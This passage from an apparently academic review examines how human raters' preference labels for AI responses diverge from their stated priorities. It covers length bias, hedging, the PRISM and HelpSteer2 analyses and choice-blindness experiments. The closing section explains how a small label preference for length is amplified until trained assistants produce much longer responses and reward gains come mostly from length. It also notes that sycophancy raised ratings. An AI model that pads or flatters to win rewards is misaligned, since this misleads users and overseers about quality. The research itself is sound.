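The table ranks the properties by how directly experiments show that they change people's judgments, with the most direct evidence first. Length comes before hedging because the studies of length measured actual choices between responses, even though the hedging experiments controlled the content better.

| Property | Best evidence | Main doubt |
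|---|---|---|
| Length | Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer, and lawyers' choices shifted | Longer versions may contain more useful material |
| Hedging | Steyvers and colleagues kept the answer fixed, and participants believed hedged versions less | Participants did not choose between responses |
| Factual errors | Wu and Aji's experts rated answers with planted errors much lower | Few expert comparisons, and a weak effect among crowdworkers |
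| Spelling and grammar | Wu and Aji's raters gave answers with language errors somewhat lower ratings | Modest differences, and the answers also differed in content |
| Warmth | Participants in *The Decision to Verify* agreed more with a warm chatbot | Significant only for wrong answers |
| Complexity | Hosking and colleagues' complex responses scored slightly higher | Content and assertiveness changed too |
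| Formatting | Regressions on Arena votes | Nobody changed the formatting of those responses |

None of these experiments compared what raters said they valued with their own choices, so all the effects in the table are drivers.

### Where experiments and regressions disagree

In a regression on Yang and colleagues' original data, the size of the difference in word count did not significantly predict how often lawyers chose the better version. They chose it 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. In the follow-up, however, reversing which document was longer changed many of the lawyers' choices. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may respond to which document is longer rather than to how much longer it is.

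Arena's style control instead treats the effect as growing steadily with the relative difference in length. If voters behave like these lawyers, style control would underestimate the advantage of a slightly longer answer and overestimate that of a much longer one. Hosking and colleagues also found that scores rose with length only up to a point, after which responses became repetitive.

Spelling and grammar mistakes were too rare to receive any weight in Hosking and colleagues' regression, but experimenters can add as many as they need. When Wu and Aji added such mistakes to 100-word answers, crowdworkers' ratings fell by 50 points for spelling and 76 for grammar.

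The evidence also conflicts on whether errors or length matter more. In Hu and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries, which raters could check against a short post, invented facts mattered more than length. Errors also mattered more to Wu and Aji's experts, but length mattered more to their crowdworkers, who had to rely on their own knowledge or look things up. Which matters more probably depends on how easily raters can check the facts and how much effort they make.

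## Comparing stated and measured weights in the same raters

Policy capturing tests most directly whether labels depart from stated criteria, because it compares the weights a rater reports with the weights inferred from the same rater's judgments. Psychologists have mostly found that the two partly match. Chen and colleagues cite Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) and Reilly and Doherty (1992) for the finding that people have real but incomplete insight into their own weights, and that the apparent amount of insight depends on how researchers measure it.

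Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with plausible theories about what should have mattered. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes their experiment with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they described differences between the pairs and never mentioned position. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, raters will correctly report influences they would expect, such as a correct answer, and will often miss those they wouldn't.

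### An example with two raters

Suppose two raters score the same four responses, which differ only in length and in whether they contain an error. Rater 1 has said that accuracy matters more to her than length, and Rater 2 has said the opposite. The scores are invented.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short, one error | 50 | 54 |
| Short, no error | 60 | 58 |
| Long, one error | 70 | 78 |
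| Long, no error | 80 | 82 |

Removing the error adds 10 points to Rater 1's score and 4 to Rater 2's. Extra length adds 20 points for Rater 1 and 24 for Rater 2. These differences are the raters' captured weights. Real scores also vary randomly, and real responses differ in many ways at once, so the researcher needs many more responses and a regression to estimate the weights.

Rater 1's apparent inconsistency depends on how much longer the long responses were. Length changed her scores twice as much as accuracy did. If the long responses had been only slightly longer, length might have added 5 points, and she would have looked consistent without any change in her values.

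Comparing the two raters avoids this problem because both saw the same responses. Rater 1 says she cares more about accuracy than Rater 2 does, and she rewards it by 6 points more. Her stated priorities therefore predict how she differs from Rater 2, even though length moved her scores more than accuracy did. Chen and colleagues compared raters this way.

### What PRISM participants rewarded

The October 2026 working paper covers 1,396 PRISM participants and the 29,347 scores they gave to opening responses from 21 models. Participants held a median of six conversations. The median gap between the highest and lowest scores in a conversation was 52 points, so there were real differences to explain.

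To measure each person's relative priorities, Chen and colleagues subtracted the person's average importance rating from each of their seven ratings, then divided by the standard deviation of those ratings. A participant whose ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and who gives factuality 95, has a relative priority of 1.5 for factuality. The 33 people who gave seven identical ratings have no relative priorities and are excluded from these comparisons.

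The researchers then computed twelve features from the text of each response. They designed seven as stand-ins, or text proxies, for the seven qualities in the survey. The other five were properties that the survey had not asked about. They fitted the regression

score = conversation term + Σ βₖ · (feature k) + model term + position term + error.

The conversation term removes everything that the responses to one prompt share, including how generous the participant is with points. The model term removes the general strength of the model that wrote the response.

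Each weight in the table is the number of rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, using the standard deviation across responses to the same prompt. The last column shows how well each text proxy tracks the quality as participants saw it. It gives the standardised relation between the chosen response's advantage on the feature and the participant's own rating of that response on the quality, with 0 meaning no relation.

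| Feature | Surveyed quality it should match | Weight | Relation to the perceived quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 5.56 | – |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | 3.69 | 0.01 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | – | −2.14 | – |
| Lists and headings | – | 1.93 | – |
| Few defects, such as cut-off sentences | Well-written and coherent | 1.58 | 0.09 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Reflects my values | 0.83 | 0.02 |
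| Phrases such as "some people argue" | Covers several viewpoints | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Numerals and capitalised words | Factual and informative | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| Positive sentiment | – | 0.19 | – |
| Praise and validation | – | 0.09 | – |
| Varied vocabulary | Creative and inspiring | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Warnings and caveats | Safe | 0.05 | −0.01 |

Length has the largest weight, even though the models were told to stay within 50 words. Model and position alone explain 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raises this to 25.6%. The survey and the feature list therefore leave out most of what moved the scores.

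After the opening turn, participants compared two responses from the same model, so differences in model strength could not produce a length effect. Longer responses still scored 1.84 points higher per standard deviation of length.

The text proxies should be read with caution, because the last column shows that only two of the seven are clearly related to the quality they stand for. Length (0.09) was the best predictor of whether a response seemed factual and informative, ahead of numerals and names. Participants weren't necessarily fooled by length, since longer responses usually do contain more information.

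### Three ways to measure the same quality

To test whether priorities match rewards, Chen and colleagues let each participant's weight on a quality depend on that participant's stated priority:

weight = β + γ · (relative priority).

A positive γ means that people who give the quality a higher priority also reward it more. The planned estimates of γ for the seven text proxies averaged about 0.1 rating points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), which is indistinguishable from no match between stated priorities and ratings. For factuality, the estimate was −0.30, with a standard error of 0.28.

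They then replaced the proxies with two measures closer to what participants perceive. One is a weighted mix of all twelve features, with weights chosen to predict how participants had rated chosen responses on the quality. The other uses only the reputation of the model that wrote the response, meaning how highly other participants had rated that model's chosen responses on the quality. The researchers built both measures from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

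| Measure of the quality | Average γ, tested alone | Average γ, all three tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Mix of twelve features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Model's reputation among other participants | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Participants who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other people saw as strong on it. The estimates were largest for helpfulness (1.50) and fluency (1.43), smaller for factuality (0.71, with a standard error of 0.34), and near zero for values (0.17).

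The match between people's stated priorities and the models' reputations is at least partly specific to the quality people named, although the seven reputations correlate at 0.92 on average and could simply reflect how good a model is overall. Chen and colleagues subtracted each model's average reputation, and the remaining differences still gave a γ of 0.29. They also paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality, for example safety with creativity, and the average γ fell to −0.06.

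It is also small. Raising a participant's priority by one standard deviation changes the weight on the matching reputation by about one rating point, while length alone has a weight of 5.56. The researchers had not publicly registered their analysis plan, and they added the comparison of the three measures after writing it, so the comparison needs repeating on other data.

None of the three measures checks whether a response is true, which is a more serious limit for the question of accuracy. A model can gain a reputation for being factual by sounding authoritative. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, even though the researchers found many there. If PRISM participants made the same mistake, those who care most about facts would have rewarded a confident model for facts it got wrong, and the analysis would count this as a match.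 The study is good evidence that people who say they value factual responses prefer models that come across as factual, but it doesn't show whether they penalise falsehoods more than other people do.

PRISM is public, so researchers could fact-check responses to prompts with checkable answers and re-estimate γ using the number of errors as the measure. The sample would be smaller because many of the prompts concern values or controversies, but this would be the first direct test of the claim most people care about.

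### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants' written feedback can show whether they knew that length affected their scores, which their stated priorities could not. For each conversation, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the participant's *other* conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones.

Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. The weight is 6.16 points lower for someone who asked for shorter answers in all of their other conversations than for someone who never asked. Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of them would have a weight of about 2.5 instead of 5.56, and someone who asked for longer answers in half would have about 8.6. The effect remained when the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations (−3.50), so participants weren't just describing scores they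 had just given. How participants prioritized the seven surveyed qualities added no detectable information about their length weight.

This is some of the best evidence that raters have insight into how a surface feature affects their scores. It also suggests that this insight is limited, because on these estimates even people who often asked for brevity tended to score the longer response higher. But the answers were around 57 words long, so a person could find one response too wordy and still prefer 70 words to 40.

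Two details are reasons for caution. Feedback on a conversation did not predict the length weight in that conversation (−0.39, within the noise). Perhaps people complain about length when all four responses are too short or too long, which doesn't affect the choice between them, but this is a guess. The text search behind the measure is also rough. It found requests for shorter answers from roughly 100 people, but the independent coder could check only 22 such conversations. Most of the others were presumably among the texts the researchers used to develop the search rules and then set aside.

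### Four explanations for a weak match

Chen and colleagues consider four reasons why stated priorities might fail to match ratings, which can all be true at once.

Limited self-insight could explain the weak match between stated and measured weights only if it is partial. If participants did not know at all what they valued, the match should stay weak however the qualities are measured. But it improved when the measure came closer to people's perceptions, and requests about length predicted the weight on length. Participants may instead lack insight into how they perceive a quality, which the survey can't detect. Suppose a participant wants factual responses, and length makes responses seem factual to her without her noticing. She rewards what she says she values, as she perceives it, but she is wrong about what moves her scores.

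Most of the text proxies barely tracked the qualities they stood for, which explains a good part of their result. The explanation would be stronger if the mix of twelve features had clearly outperformed the proxies. Its average γ was higher, but the difference could be due to chance, and the mix also predicted new participants' perceptions badly, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.12.

Aggregation could produce the high γ for reputation even if perception plays no special role. A reputation averages many people's opinions, which cancels much of the random error, and a less noisy measure gives a stronger relationship. The reputations also come only from responses that participants had chosen. Pairing priorities with the wrong qualities rules out general quality as the full explanation, but not a difference in noise.

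The last explanation is that preferences shift with the request, which a survey with one number per quality cannot record. The weight on length rose by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics and by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. In controversial conversations, participants also penalised refusals less and cared less about how similar the response was to the prompt.

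Context and poor measures have the clearest support as explanations for the differences between stated and measured weights, and neither implies that raters are mistaken about themselves. The evidence for limited self-insight is weaker, mainly because the study could not observe how a response comes to seem accurate to a rater, which is where limited self-insight would matter most.

### Using what a person says to predict their choices

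A developer may care more about whether stated priorities help predict a person's choices than about why the match is weak. Chen and colleagues tested this on held-out conversations. A pooled model, with the same weights for everyone, ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. They then added various kinds of personal information.

| Addition to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
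|---|---|
| Stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, applied to model reputations | +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| The person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Requests and comments in the person's other feedback | +0.13 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | +1.11 |

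Adding the most useful personal information corrected the predictions for about 13 pairs in 10,000. Replacing the linear regression with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, corrected about 111 in 10,000 without any personal information.

The weight on length varied a good deal between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23 (both in units of the participant's own spread of scores). If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses, but they are hard to identify. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02. Simulated participants with real differences of this size produced correlations almost as low, so six conversations per person are too few to measure individual weights reliably.

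Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected more choices per person, which should help. In *LiteraryTaste*, they asked 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, including how important they found twelve qualities such as original style and rich characters. Each reader then chose between 100 pairs of literary snippets of about 150 words. A model trained on one reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, while a model of the majority's choices reached 67.7%. Adding survey answers to a model trained on a reader's own choices did not reliably improve its predictions.

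The advantage of the personal models is probably smaller than it looks. Chung and colleagues tested each model on ten choices at a time after each of ten rounds of training, and kept the round that scored best on the test choices. If they picked the best round separately for each set of ten, and the rounds' predictions were unrelated, a model that guessed at random would score about 74%. The real inflation is smaller because successive rounds make similar predictions, but picking the best round still inflates these scores much more than those for the majority's choices, which they tested on larger sets. They also used larger sets to test the models that included survey answers, which makes the comparison unfair to stated preferences.

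Their survey also has the same problem as the text proxies in PRISM. A reader who values a gripping plot can make little use of that criterion when judging a 150-word extract. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a separate set of weights to each reader's judgments of creative writing and found that general readers and literary experts mostly fell into different groups. It has no stated weights to compare with the fitted ones, so it shows that readers differ but not whether they know how they differ.

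### PRISM participants two years later

Priorities might also fail to predict ratings because people change their minds, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most people's stated preferences changed little over two years. In September 2025, the study brought back 530 PRISM participants and showed them the instructions they had written for an AI model in 2023. Of the participants, 92.0% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, even though the share using language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Showing people their own words probably encourages them to agree, and 46.8% chose to edit the text, but the edits were mostly small.

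Participants then talked to four models at once without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B;
- the same model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- a version trained in the same way that also learned a profile of each participant from their ratings;
- a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its prompt.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the generic model 5.8 points below the model with a learned profile and 4.3 points below the model trained on pooled ratings. Individual data therefore added about 1.5 points to the gain from pooled ratings, which fits the small gains Chen and colleagues found.

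The model with a written description scored 3.6 points lower than the generic one, but for half of the participants the description contained only demographic facts. This version averaged 52 points, while descriptions that drew on the participant's stated preferences and past conversations averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. Responses from the models with descriptions were the shortest, at 262 characters on average against 306 for the generic model, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the first choice by 1.57. Once the researchers controlled for length, the disadvantage in participants' choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant, so the comparison reflects response length as much as the use of stated preferences.

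Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for several traits. With length held constant, each extra point for specific, tailored content (on a scale from 1 to 10) was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, and each extra point for sycophancy with a rating 2.3 points higher. Many participants had asked for guidance tailored to them, so the higher ratings for specific content match what they said. The researchers did not compare sycophancy with what each participant had written, so it is unclear whether rewarding it conflicts with anyone's stated criteria.

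PRISM-X also shows a limit on how well any stated criterion could match a label. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations within minutes, but they ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time. If a person's ratings and rankings disagree this often, we cannot expect a survey answer from another day to predict either one very well.

### Justifying a choice one did not make

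Rationales are also reports about a rater's own judgment, and Wu tested them using choice blindness. In the original experiments (Johansson et al., 2005), people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed some of them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained in detail why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

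Wu had 50 online participants compare pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. For four of each participant's 20 pairs, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped cases (9%). Language models then sorted the justifications by which response they described, and Wu reports manual checks of the results.

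| What the justification described | Cases |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| The response the participant had really chosen | 69 |
| The response the participant had rejected | 42 |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

In one of the 42 cases, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Anyone counting rationales would record accuracy as the reason for this participant's choice.

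Wu concludes that people form preferences while being asked about them, and that labels are less stable than people assume when they train models on them. The experiment supports a narrower claim. It doesn't show that participants' original choices were arbitrary, because they made them before the swap. In 69 cases they described the response they had originally picked, which suggests that they remembered their reasons and paid little attention to the page. Nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants stayed silent out of politeness or indifference. Many of the pairs may also have been hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and a swap between two similar answers is easy to miss.

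The 42 cases, about a fifth of the swaps, still show that a rater's stated reason may not be what caused the choice. People gave fluent, specific reasons that cannot have led to their choices, because the reasons described the responses they had rejected. Wu found no difference in length or timing between justifications for unnoticed swaps and ordinary ones, so neither measure would help to filter them out.

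Raters' reasons may be more dependable when they have to attach them to particular passages. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared human and machine translations and highlighted the good and bad parts of each. In 691 of 755 judgments (91.5%), the reader preferred the version with the better balance of good over bad highlighting. Readers could have highlighted passages to fit a preference they had already formed, so the figure shows that their highlights matched their preferences, but not that they knew what caused those preferences. Swapping the two translations before the highlighting, as Wu did with responses, would show how much of that consistency comes from the text.

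## Whether guidelines, expertise and time bring labels closer to stated criteria

Telling raters to put correctness first may make them take off more points for errors they notice. But they can only notice an error if they have the knowledge, the time or a way to look things up. The clearest way to test a change in guidelines, expertise, time or tools is to have two groups judge the same responses, one with the change and one without it. Few studies do this, and there is particularly little evidence on guidelines.

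### Guidelines that rank substance above style

Wang and colleagues told their HelpSteer2-Preference raters to rank correctness above formatting, search the internet when unsure of a fact, penalise unnecessary length, and prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. The last instruction works against the usual advantage of confident wording. But while raters were told to label a response "much better" when it was correct and the other wasn't, they could also use that label for major differences in readability and formatting.

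Every rater worked under these guidelines, so there is no comparison group. The best available evidence is the scores that raters gave each response before choosing between them. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected scores from 0 to 4 for five qualities, with at least three raters per response. The table shows how strongly each property correlated with helpfulness in that dataset and in its predecessor, HelpSteer, which had one rater per response.

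| Property | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
| Length in characters | 0.195 | 0.085 |

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores rose by about 0.94 points for each additional point for correctness, but by only 0.10 points for each additional point for verbosity. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced these raters less than it did the raters in HelpSteer.

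The guidelines probably don't explain the change, because the newer ones were mostly derived from the older ones. Stronger models generated the HelpSteer2 responses, which were three times as long, and most prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT instead of business tasks. Averaging several raters' scores also reduces random error, which tends to raise correlations.

A correlation of 0.06 doesn't show that length has little effect on choices, either. The correlation is calculated across responses to different prompts, while a preference label compares two responses to the same prompt. If difficult prompts get long answers with more mistakes, the correlation could be near zero even though raters prefer the longer answer to each prompt. It would also be low if scores rise with length and then fall, as Hosking and colleagues found.

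The researchers measured agreement between raters with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance).

Agreement between raters on helpfulness (κ) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during the project. The researchers clarified the guidelines for unusual cases, but they also removed unreliable raters and kept only the three most similar judgments of each response. Choosing similar judgments raises agreement even if nobody understands the task better, so it is unknown how much the clearer guidelines contributed. The process took about 1,000 raters, compared with 200 for HelpSteer, and the team discarded around half of all annotations.

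### What a correlation of 0.94 can mean

Raters will give similar scores for correctness and helpfulness if they check facts and care about them, if their first impression affects both scores, or if they believe a confident but false answer.

The definitions also make the correctness and helpfulness scores more alike. Correctness in HelpSteer2 includes completeness, so a response that contains no false information but leaves out a little scores 3 out of 4. The same omission will usually make the response less helpful.

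In the final filtering step, Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of the samples because raters' helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. This raised κ by 0.085 for helpfulness, as one would expect, but also by 0.078 for correctness. For verbosity, κ rose by only 0.012. Raters who disagreed about helpfulness therefore tended to disagree about correctness too. One may have found an error that the other missed, or they may have had different first impressions.

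Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing one property of a response at a time. If they put a false date in a well-written response, raters who check facts should lower both scores, while raters who go by impressions should lower neither. If they make the writing clumsier without changing the facts, only raters who go by impressions should lower the correctness score. Hosking and colleagues came close to this second test when they used mismatched responses as an attention check, and crowdworkers did mark those responses as less factual.

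Another test would use data that HelpSteer2's raters already supplied. They recorded how confident they were in each correctness score, and could mark that they had been unable to verify key information. If helpfulness and correctness scores correlate as strongly in those cases as in the rest, fact-checking cannot explain the correlation.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Wu and Aji's comparison of crowdworkers and experts is the best evidence on expertise, because both groups judged the same answers. Among crowdworkers, several major errors lowered an answer's rating about half as much as halving its length did, while among experts the errors lowered it twice as much as halving the length did.

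Almost all of this change comes from the experts' heavier penalty for errors. Both groups penalized short answers about equally. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study were also sensitive to length, although they were judging work in their own profession.

The experts were not specialists in the questions they judged, so they may have done better because they read more carefully. The study shows that errors influenced one group more than the other, but not that the experts followed their own criteria more closely, because neither group was asked what they valued.

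Raters' claims of expertise can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers. Local students, whose first language was not English, were right 80.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the recruitment site's category of "English language" expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics. Selecting raters by testing them on responses with known errors would be safer than asking about their background.

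Experts may also apply a different standard. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and median agreement between the groups was only 0.33. The paper attributes this partly to crowdworkers' attention to what the speaker seemed to intend rather than what they expressed. Expert labels could therefore be further from ordinary users' criteria for a supportive response. This is less of a concern for factual accuracy, because most users would also want an expert to correct a wrong date.

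### Time, search and model-written critiques

Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of responses overall and £0.60 to mark the errors in a pair. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than 83 seconds on the first task and 166 seconds on the second. In that time, raters marking errors had to read both responses, consider at least seven kinds of error, and look up facts online. They had little time to search, so it is not surprising that they marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers found.

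More time may not be enough. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study had about four minutes per question and could run the code, but still overlooked many incorrect answers. The two studies used very different tasks, and neither varied the time limit or compared raters with and without search, so the size of either effect is unknown.

A more detailed task adds less time when raters already read carefully. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 455 seconds per pair to mark the passages they liked and disliked, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took for a plain choice. The prompts were deliberately hard and the responses long, so even a plain choice required careful reading. Error marking cost Hosking and colleagues twice as much as overall scoring, probably because their raters gave overall scores so quickly.

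A language model could save raters time by pointing out possible errors, but they might accept its claims without checking. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels shifted toward those a language model suggested. The task was deliberately ambiguous, so the result doesn't show whether they would have accepted a false factual claim. A critique that identifies a specific date as wrong also gives the rater something to check, unlike a suggested label.

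Researchers could test whether raters check a model's critiques or simply trust them by mixing true critiques with false ones. Suppose raters find 20% of errors unaided and 70% with critiques, but also accept 60% of the false critiques. They would find more errors mainly because they trusted the model, and their labels would be only about as reliable as its critiques.

### Marking errors before giving a score

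Crowdworkers who marked errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed those errors more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, although a halo effect could also explain it. Marking errors didn't make raters harsher in general. In the first experiment, the two groups' average scores for each source of text differed by at most 0.13 on the five-point scale. Falcon 40B's score fell the most, from 3.79 to 3.66, although crowdworkers had marked fewer factual errors in its responses than in any other source's. In the second experiment, the group that marked errors gave all five models slightly higher scores than the other group did.

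These averages can't rule out a larger penalty for factual errors. Crowdworkers marked such errors in only 6% of the texts in the first experiment, so even an extra penalty of a full point would lower the average by just 0.06 points. Even if priming made raters give more weight to the errors they had marked, it may not have helped them find more of the real ones, and an error that a rater overlooks in a confident answer can't lower a score based on her marks.

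Priming would distort labels used to estimate which response users would choose by themselves, but a developer who wants an accurate assistant might welcome it, as long as the error marks are mostly right.

The HelpSteer2-Preference raters also scored separate qualities before choosing between responses. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the final preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. Raters may have chosen to match the scores they had just given, and no group chose before scoring, so it is unclear whether scoring changed anyone's choice. Raters still preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, where a small difference in style could most easily decide the label.

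### Raters who contradict themselves

Better guidelines and more time can help only if raters have a preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not reflect a settled preference. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- a non-attitude, where the rater has no opinion but answers because the task requires it
- a constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out
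- a measurement artifact, such as a score from someone who misread the task
- a genuine preference, which should stay fairly stable over time and across wordings

PRISM looked for participants who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same, and PRISM classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

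This is weaker evidence of missing preferences than it appears. PRISM participants scored up to four opening responses side by side, so they could reasonably give a plain greeting a lower score when the alternatives were better. The researchers also used the content of an exchange to classify it, so their finding that inconsistent scores for generic exchanges were always non-attitudes follows partly from how they defined the category.

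The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. When they removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness.

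The scale could produce part of this pattern. Someone who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 can never differ from themselves by more than 10 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can differ by much more. The changed verdicts also aren't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Filtering requires some repeated items, which add cost, although the researchers suggest a small subset might be enough. Developers probably can't screen raters in advance instead, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency.

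These results concern harm and may not apply to factual errors, since a rater with no settled view on what is harmful may still reliably object to a wrong date. But where a rater has no preference, a mismatch between her label and her stated criteria is not evidence that she lacks insight into her preferences.

### Noise and the pull towards length

Random answers make a preference for length look weaker. Suppose a share e of the labels are coin flips, and the longer response wins a share p of the rest. Its overall share of wins is

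e/2 + (1 − e)p.

Random error can't explain why longer responses do better with PRISM participants, Scale's users and the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study. If every label were a coin flip, the longer response would win half the time. If 30% of the labels are coin flips and the longer response wins 60% of all comparisons, it must win about 64% of the others.

Constructed preferences could explain this. A rater with no clear view on which of two essays is better may choose the one that looks more thorough, and many raters may do the same. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that a better statistical model of noise would not solve the problem, because some inconsistency depends on features such as wording or order, and more labels will not average it out. They did not test whether length has this effect.

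Removing inconsistent raters could increase the labels' bias toward longer responses. A rater who always picks the longer response is consistent and would be kept, while one who weighs detail against accuracy may change her mind about a close pair and be removed.

### Which changes help raters find errors

Choosing better raters has the most direct support, because Wu and Aji's experts penalised planted errors much more than crowdworkers did. Extra time, search and reliable critiques should also help raters catch errors, but no one has yet measured their benefits on a common set of responses. Marking errors before scoring changes the scores, though how much it improves them depends on how accurate the marks are. The main evidence for guidelines is that HelpSteer2-Preference raters seldom wrote about tone, but the guidelines may have changed only what raters wrote, not which responses they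 preferred.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving raters the same pairs of responses, with planted errors and varied lengths, and randomly assigning them to one of four conditions:

| | Two minutes, no search | Ten minutes with search |
|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Correctness ranked first | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If Group 3 writes more about correctness than Group 1 but chooses the same responses, the guidelines changed only the rationales. If Group 2 finds more of the planted errors than Group 1 and chooses accurate responses more often, raters already cared about accuracy but lacked the means to act on it. Asking all raters about their priorities beforehand would also show whether either change brings their choices closer to their own criteria rather than the researchers'.

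## What reward models and assistants take over from the labels

A tendency in the labels, such as a preference for longer responses, can weaken or grow when a reward model learns from them, and again when the assistant learns from the reward model. To trace the preference for length, researchers need to know how often raters choose the longer response, how strongly the reward model's scores rise with length, and how much longer the assistant's responses become.

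### How a weak tendency can grow

Suppose the longer of two responses wins 55.7% of the comparisons in a dataset, and a reward model learns nothing else from the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it gives the longer response a score that is higher by

ln(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23.

This difference predicts a 55.7% chance of winning, which matches the labels exactly. But anyone who uses the reward model to pick the better of two responses will get the longer one every time.

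Training the assistant can have the same effect. Developers often train it to maximise

average reward − λ · (KL divergence from the original model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a long and a short response were equally likely at first, a difference of 0.23 makes the long one about 300 times as likely as the short one when λ is 0.04, and about 7 times as likely when λ is 0.12.

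Training may stop well before it reaches this solution, and real reward models respond to more than length. Still, training can turn a 56–44 preference into a near certainty even if the reward model describes the labels perfectly.

### Length in labels, rewards and responses

The 55.7% and both values of λ come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of all three steps that used three datasets. Human raters had compared the answers in WebGPT, and upvotes on a technical forum determined the winners in Stack. RLCD had no raters, because its creators prompted a model to write better and worse responses.

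| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average response before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average response after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from longer responses. The 2% is uncertain because few responses from before and after training were of similar length, but the share was still only 15% when a higher λ kept the assistant closer to its original behaviour.

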